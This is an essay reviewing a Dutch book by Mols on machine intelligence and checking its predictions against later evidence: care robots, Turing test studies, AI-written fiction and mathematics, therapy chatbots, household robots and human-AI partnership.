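Of his bad examples, Mols is most troubled by robots built to keep old people company. In a scene he describes from the Dutch television documentary *RoboLove* (2006), a woman in a wheelchair meets an iCat, a talking robot cat made by Philips. She strokes its head to wake it. It introduces itself as Fibi and asks her name, but she has trouble making out what it says. When she asks it to speak up, it answers that it doesn't understand. She raises her voice, and it repeats this in the same monotone. Eventually the supervisor has to tell her what the cat is saying. Mols points out that her tone and body language made it obvious that she couldn't hear.

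Better speech recognition and a volume control would have solved much of this, so the scene is mainly evidence about a 2006 product. Mols's deeper objection would apply even to a robot that worked perfectly. He argues that these people need attention most, and that something that isn't born, feels no pain and doesn't die can only pretend to give it.

His other example, a furry robot seal called Paro, did work, in its way. Paro responds to touch and sound, and its Japanese inventor, Takanori Shibata, had sold several thousand at about $6,000 each. Shibata had first tried a robot cat, but people compared it with real cats, whereas few had ever encountered a real seal. In an American nursing home, a depressed 72-year-old woman whose son had broken off contact stroked Paro and told it that life was hard. It turned its head, blinked and cooed, which touched her.

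Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who has interviewed hundreds of people about their machines, asks what something without a life cycle can know about your death or your pain. She found that most older people preferred a human being to a robot animal when they had the choice, and that they liked the researchers' attention more than anything else in her research sessions. Improvements in mood in studies of such robots may therefore be due to the visitors who bring the robots. Noel Sharkey fears that once care robots have proved themselves, it will be tempting to leave old people entirely to them.

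But the woman with the seal had no other visitors, so for someone like her, the immediate alternative to Paro may be nobody at all. Mols describes an experiment that bears on this choice. The American psychologist Peter Kahn gave stressful tasks to three groups of thirty people. One group sat by a window overlooking nature, another saw the same view on a large plasma screen, and the third faced a blank wall. The window group recovered from the stress fastest, while the screen group did no better than the wall group. Kahn then hung similar screens in windowless offices for six weeks, and the workers said they were happy with them. He concluded that technological nature was probably better than no nature, but not as good as real nature.

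The measurements in these studies support Mols, though groups of thirty could easily miss a small benefit, while people's own reports favour the screens. A 2017 trial of Paro also had mixed results. Wendy Moyle and colleagues compared the seal, the same seal with its robotics switched off, and ordinary care among 415 Australian nursing-home residents with dementia. Paro improved mood and agitation more than ordinary care did, but its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that it engaged people more. A soft toy may therefore provide much of the comfort, which supports Mols's doubts about the robotics more than his doubts about the comfort.

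Jonker was much less worried. In Delta's *Rise of the sexbots*, he compared care robots to Snowy, Tintin's dog, and said that people would tire of the robots' company, as he had tired of days spent programming, and go out to meet others. Going out is easier for a professor than for someone in a nursing home. His mother made a better case. He told the Rathenau Institute that she had friends for company but would like a robot that did things when it suited her, so that she didn't have to wait until a carer had time.

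Mols wouldn't object to that, since he wants robots to do physical jobs, such as lifting people out of bed, and people to do the talking. But Jonker thought it was harder to build a robot that could do the lifting. A motor strong enough to pick someone up can also deliver a fatal blow, so he expected home robots to be clever but physically weak for the next ten years. He thought they might well learn to respond sensibly to people's emotions before anyone could give them a safe body.

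## How have the book's predictions held up?

Jonker's guess about the order of events has held up well. By December 2026, programs could pass for people in typed conversation, while household robots still had trouble with stairs and closed doors. Mols had expected little from either. Many of his predictions contain the word "never", so a single counterexample can refute them but they can't be confirmed, however much time passes.

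### Conversation

In chapter 8, Mols wrote that if a computer ever passed the Turing Test, it would do so by tricks, and that passing this way would be "practically irrelevant". *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first strong evidence of a pass. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a version with longer conversations.

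In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program on a split screen for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The 126 students and 158 online workers switched between the roles of interrogator and human witness over 1,023 games. The researchers gave some programs little more than the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. For others, they added the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the program as the human.

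| Program | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so interrogators found GPT-4.5 with its persona more convincing than the real people. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met Mols's lower pass mark of three judges in ten even without a persona, but ELIZA did not.

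The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, thinks the pass hardly matters. He recalls that the chatbot Eugene Goostman got by with changing the subject, asking questions back and making jokes. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't fully explain a pass, because a program must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. The interrogators' reasons weaken that argument. They mentioned writing style more often than anything else, so a program coached to adopt a shy teenager's persona might beat an uncoached person on style alone. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have done as well with the same coaching.

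ELIZA is better evidence against Mols, because it relies entirely on tricks and interrogators correctly identified it as a machine in about three-quarters of the five-minute games. Goostman's evasions would probably not have helped much either, since verdicts that cited how a witness handled questions were among the most accurate.

A remaining objection is that people had to tell the models how to behave. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, therefore asked a model, GPT-5.2, to write its own instructions for a test in Finnish. The instructions described a student or worker aged 18 to 35 who forgets details and doesn't always finish sentences. The researchers expected the model to fail because there is relatively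 little Finnish to train on and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

The judges' reasons are directly relevant to chapter 8, where Mols says that understanding slang requires sharing the street life it comes from. In 23 assessments, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human being. They were right twice and wrong fifteen times. The judges shared Mols's assumption, which misled them because the model had learned slang without any street life.

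Mols's own tactic as a judge, asking personal questions, did a little better. In Finland, questions about memories, feelings and tastes led to somewhat more right answers than wrong ones. Segersven and Henttonen also cite a test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. But Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Perhaps such questions work only when the judge knows the experience well and the person answering has been through it.

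A program can also draw on a real person's life story. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and had it impersonate that researcher to friends and colleagues. The friends and colleagues picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed with a friend doing the same impersonation, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The players also had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper. This was partly to stop them from asking the kind of question Mols would have asked, such as what they had given the researcher for a birthday.

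Speech lagged behind text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people recognised the machine in about 84 per cent of the spoken dialogues that involved one.

Mols can still call every pass of the Turing Test a trick, because a program has to pretend to be a person to pass. But he was wrong that the method used to pass it would be irrelevant. That method was language models, and in October 2025 Mols himself put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at more than 700 million.

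### Novels, film scripts and mathematics

Mols also wrote that computers would never write a novel or a film script. Four years later, a neural network wrote the script of the short film *Sunspring*, though most of it was nonsense. In 2024 the Swiss director Peter Luisi made a full-length film, *The Last Screenwriter*, from a script credited to ChatGPT. As worded, the prediction about scripts is false. Mols presumably meant good scripts and novels, and that prediction is harder to judge.

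There is good evidence for short passages. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by AI, without knowing which was which. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers showed a six- to eightfold preference for the human writing. The other readers preferred the AI's writing, though they agreed little with one another about individual excerpts. After the researchers trained a model further on the complete works of the author it was imitating, the trained readers preferred the AI's writing too.

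Writing a novel is harder for language models than writing an excerpt of a few hundred words. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) had to prompt its models chapter by chapter, because many of them, especially the open-source ones, still had trouble with long texts. It also excluded models that broke off, repeated themselves or slipped into another language.

Literary prizes suggest that people and programs now share much of the writing. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that the organisers of Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award counted 491 of 2,107 entries in 2026 as partly AI-created. The amount of AI involvement varied widely. The winner of the top prize apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease. Another prizewinner, Rino Takinouchi, started with material from ChatGPT, fixed its confused pronouns and broken logic, and wrote a new ending.

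The organisers of France's Prix Goncourt took a different line and removed Thelyson Orelien's debut from the longlist in September 2026 after online allegations that AI had written it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. Orelien denies this and has promised to prove that he wrote the book. The case shows that a prize jury now considers it possible for a machine to write a novel of that standard, but it is no evidence that one can. A novel written by a program without a human editor and admired by critics would settle the question.

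The prediction about mathematics has fared worst. According to TEDxDelft, Mols said in his 2012 talk that computers "will never invent new mathematics". The wording is the reporter's, so Mols may have put it more carefully. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem ("Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

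The problem concerns linear operators, rules that turn each vector in a space into another while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every operator has an eigenvector, a vector that it multiplies by a number, so it maps the line through that vector into itself. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space with a countable basis also maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero vector alone and the whole space. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers verified a formal version.

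Constructing an object that mathematicians had sought for decades is inventing mathematics by any ordinary standard, even though people had posed the question. Mols had reported an earlier case from physics in *NRC* in February 2023. Mario Krenn, a quantum physicist in Vienna, had run out of ideas for an experiment and wrote a program called Melvin to search for one. Melvin found a design that went against the physicists' intuition and later worked in the laboratory. Krenn told Mols that none of the resulting paper's human authors had come up with the central idea.

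### Therapists, teachers and friends

Mols called computer therapists and educators pipe dreams, a forecast that proved wrong. "Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions" (404 Media, November 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Mols also said that we *should not want* computers in these roles, but that is a value judgement, which usage figures can't refute.

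The young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. This fits Turkle's fear that machines offering company leave people lonelier, but it fits equally well with lonely people turning to machines. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between the two explanations. About 93 per cent of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI had not entirely replaced friends for most of them.

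A trial can provide stronger evidence about cause. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published one with 210 adults, some of whom used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Users' symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, far more than those of people on the waiting list. This suggests that the chatbot was better than nothing, at least with staff monitoring the conversations. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist, which is the comparison Mols cares about.

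A Stanford review found 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 could test cause and effect, according to "Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple" (Education Week, November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither helped consistently. Someone who shares Mols's values could accept an AI that explains fractions and still want a person to notice when a child has stopped trying.

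Mols has kept to this view in his own life. In a 2023 article he describes calling his mother, who has dementia, every morning so that she takes her heart medicine while he is on the line. He asked her what she would think of a talking robot doing this instead, perhaps in his voice. She said nothing and pointed firmly at him. Mols also preferred to make the calls himself, because he could hear from her voice how she was.

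### Bodies

At TEDxDelft, Mols illustrated what robots lack with a robot vacuum cleaner that finds a scrap of paper on the floor and can't tell whether to keep it. Fourteen years later Bram Vanderborght, a roboticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, used almost the same example. He writes on the university's website that his robot vacuum cleaner can't climb to the first floor and skips any room whose door he forgets to open, and he invites readers to try describing in a few lines how a robot should tidy a child's bedroom.

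Vanderborght offers an informed opinion, not test results. He expects gradual progress and no "ChatGPT moment" for robots, although robotics companies raised $40.7 billion in 2025. He also cites the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says that robots lack the dexterity of human hands and the sense of force and touch, and that expecting them to learn these from videos is wishful thinking. If Brooks is right, robots lack the knowledge that people have written down least, which would help explain why AI could handle language before physical skills.

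In October 2025, the American company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid household robot. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it from another room, and it still took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

Cars are the main exception. In June 2024 Mols listed the fully self-driving car among the things that were still far off. That same week Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxis to everyone in San Francisco. The taxis stick to areas that Waymo has mapped, and staff can advise them remotely, but they do get around without a driver. Mols's caution has held up better for robots in the home, and no robot has yet come close to managing his night at the pub.

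### Partnership

The Turing Tango is a question, so it makes no prediction by itself. But in *Slim, slimmer, slimst*, a magazine column, Mols (2019) said that the future belonged to "hybrid intelligence" and that he would rather have an aircraft flown by a person and a machine together than by either alone.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this general idea in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but a bit less than a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to decide something, and results were significantly better in tasks where they had to create something.

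Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on recognising birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who know a subject can tell when to overrule a program, but others will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

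The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before most of today's systems, but the pattern is awkward for Mols because more tasks come to resemble the hotel reviews as machines improve. Many success stories also leave out how well people would have done by simply following the machine. Mols reports that Tokyo taxi drivers with little experience became 14 per cent more productive with a program that predicted where customers would be, while very experienced drivers gained nothing. The comparison was with drivers who had no program, so it doesn't show how a driver who simply obeyed the program would have done.

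For now, some of the most advanced work does look like a tango between people and AI. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). The company still needed programmers despite having a strong incentive to automate their work, though the figure doesn't show how long it will need them.

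Mols's criticism of the Turing Test has since gained academic support. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an article in *Science* that calls for rethinking how people measure progress in AI. According to the article, the test's focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussions of superintelligence, long after researchers stopped using the test as a formal benchmark.

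### Does understanding need a body?

Mols could accept all these results and answer that the machines still don't understand what they say. The cognitive scientist Robert French made a similar argument in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), where he wrote that only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human being could pass the Turing Test. French softened his view in 2012, when very large datasets became available. Programs without bodies have since passed the usual versions of the test, so the argument now has to be about understanding rather than passing.

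The best-known modern form of this argument is in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts impersonating one of them. This works for small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a couple of sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick and can't connect the words to them. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone.

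Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but their training text includes plenty about bears, not just small talk. *Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) provides a more interesting reply. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They found a record inside the network of which squares held which discs. When they changed that record, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Learning to predict a sequence of moves had led the network to keep track of the board those moves described.

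But a list of Othello moves determines the position completely, whereas nothing climbers write determines what it is like to be afraid on a rock face. A program trained on text can learn any structure the text contains, but may lack what people leave out. Lacking a body is therefore a plausible reason why robots fumble and why the model in the climbing test was unconvincing about fear, but a much weaker reason to expect a program to fail at mathematics.

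### What Mols has said since

Mols began to soften his thesis well before ChatGPT. In a 2016 essay, "Zij aan zij" ("Side by side"), he still believed that a machine that can't take part in human life will think differently from people. But he called such a machine a "thinking machine", saw nothing wrong with the difference, and expected the distinction between thinking machines and thinking people to blur in the distant future.

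*Hallo Robot*, published in Dutch in 2017, is more favourable to robots than *Turings tango*. According to the description of the English edition on Mols's blog, robots could soon teach our children and keep our parents company in old age. He had argued against both five years earlier. In the 2016 essay he wanted a robot as a mate and a colleague, but in 2023 he wrote that AI systems needn't be either.

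In a June 2024 guide for science journalists, Mols called the idea that humanlike AI was close "nonsense". He kept the core of his old argument, that people have a life and AI doesn't. But the guide also lists "AI is not intelligent" as a myth, because programs do things that take intelligence when people do them.

Mols's clearest change of position came in his October 2025 column about the parrot that began to think. *Turings tango* had said that computers would not become our sparring partners. In the column, which doesn't mention the book, Mols recommended treating language models as "creatieve sparringpartners" and wrote that neither intelligence nor creativity is uniquely human. He did not rank the models with Kafka or Einstein, and said that they barely understand the physical world, "for now at least".

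His *NRC* article of 12 January 2026 adds little on this point because it is an interview that mainly gives the views of Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist in Utrecht. She describes a shopkeeper in Kigali who uses AI to write product descriptions and a student in Bengaluru who uses it to translate homework, and says that people like them rarely talk about AI in grand terms.
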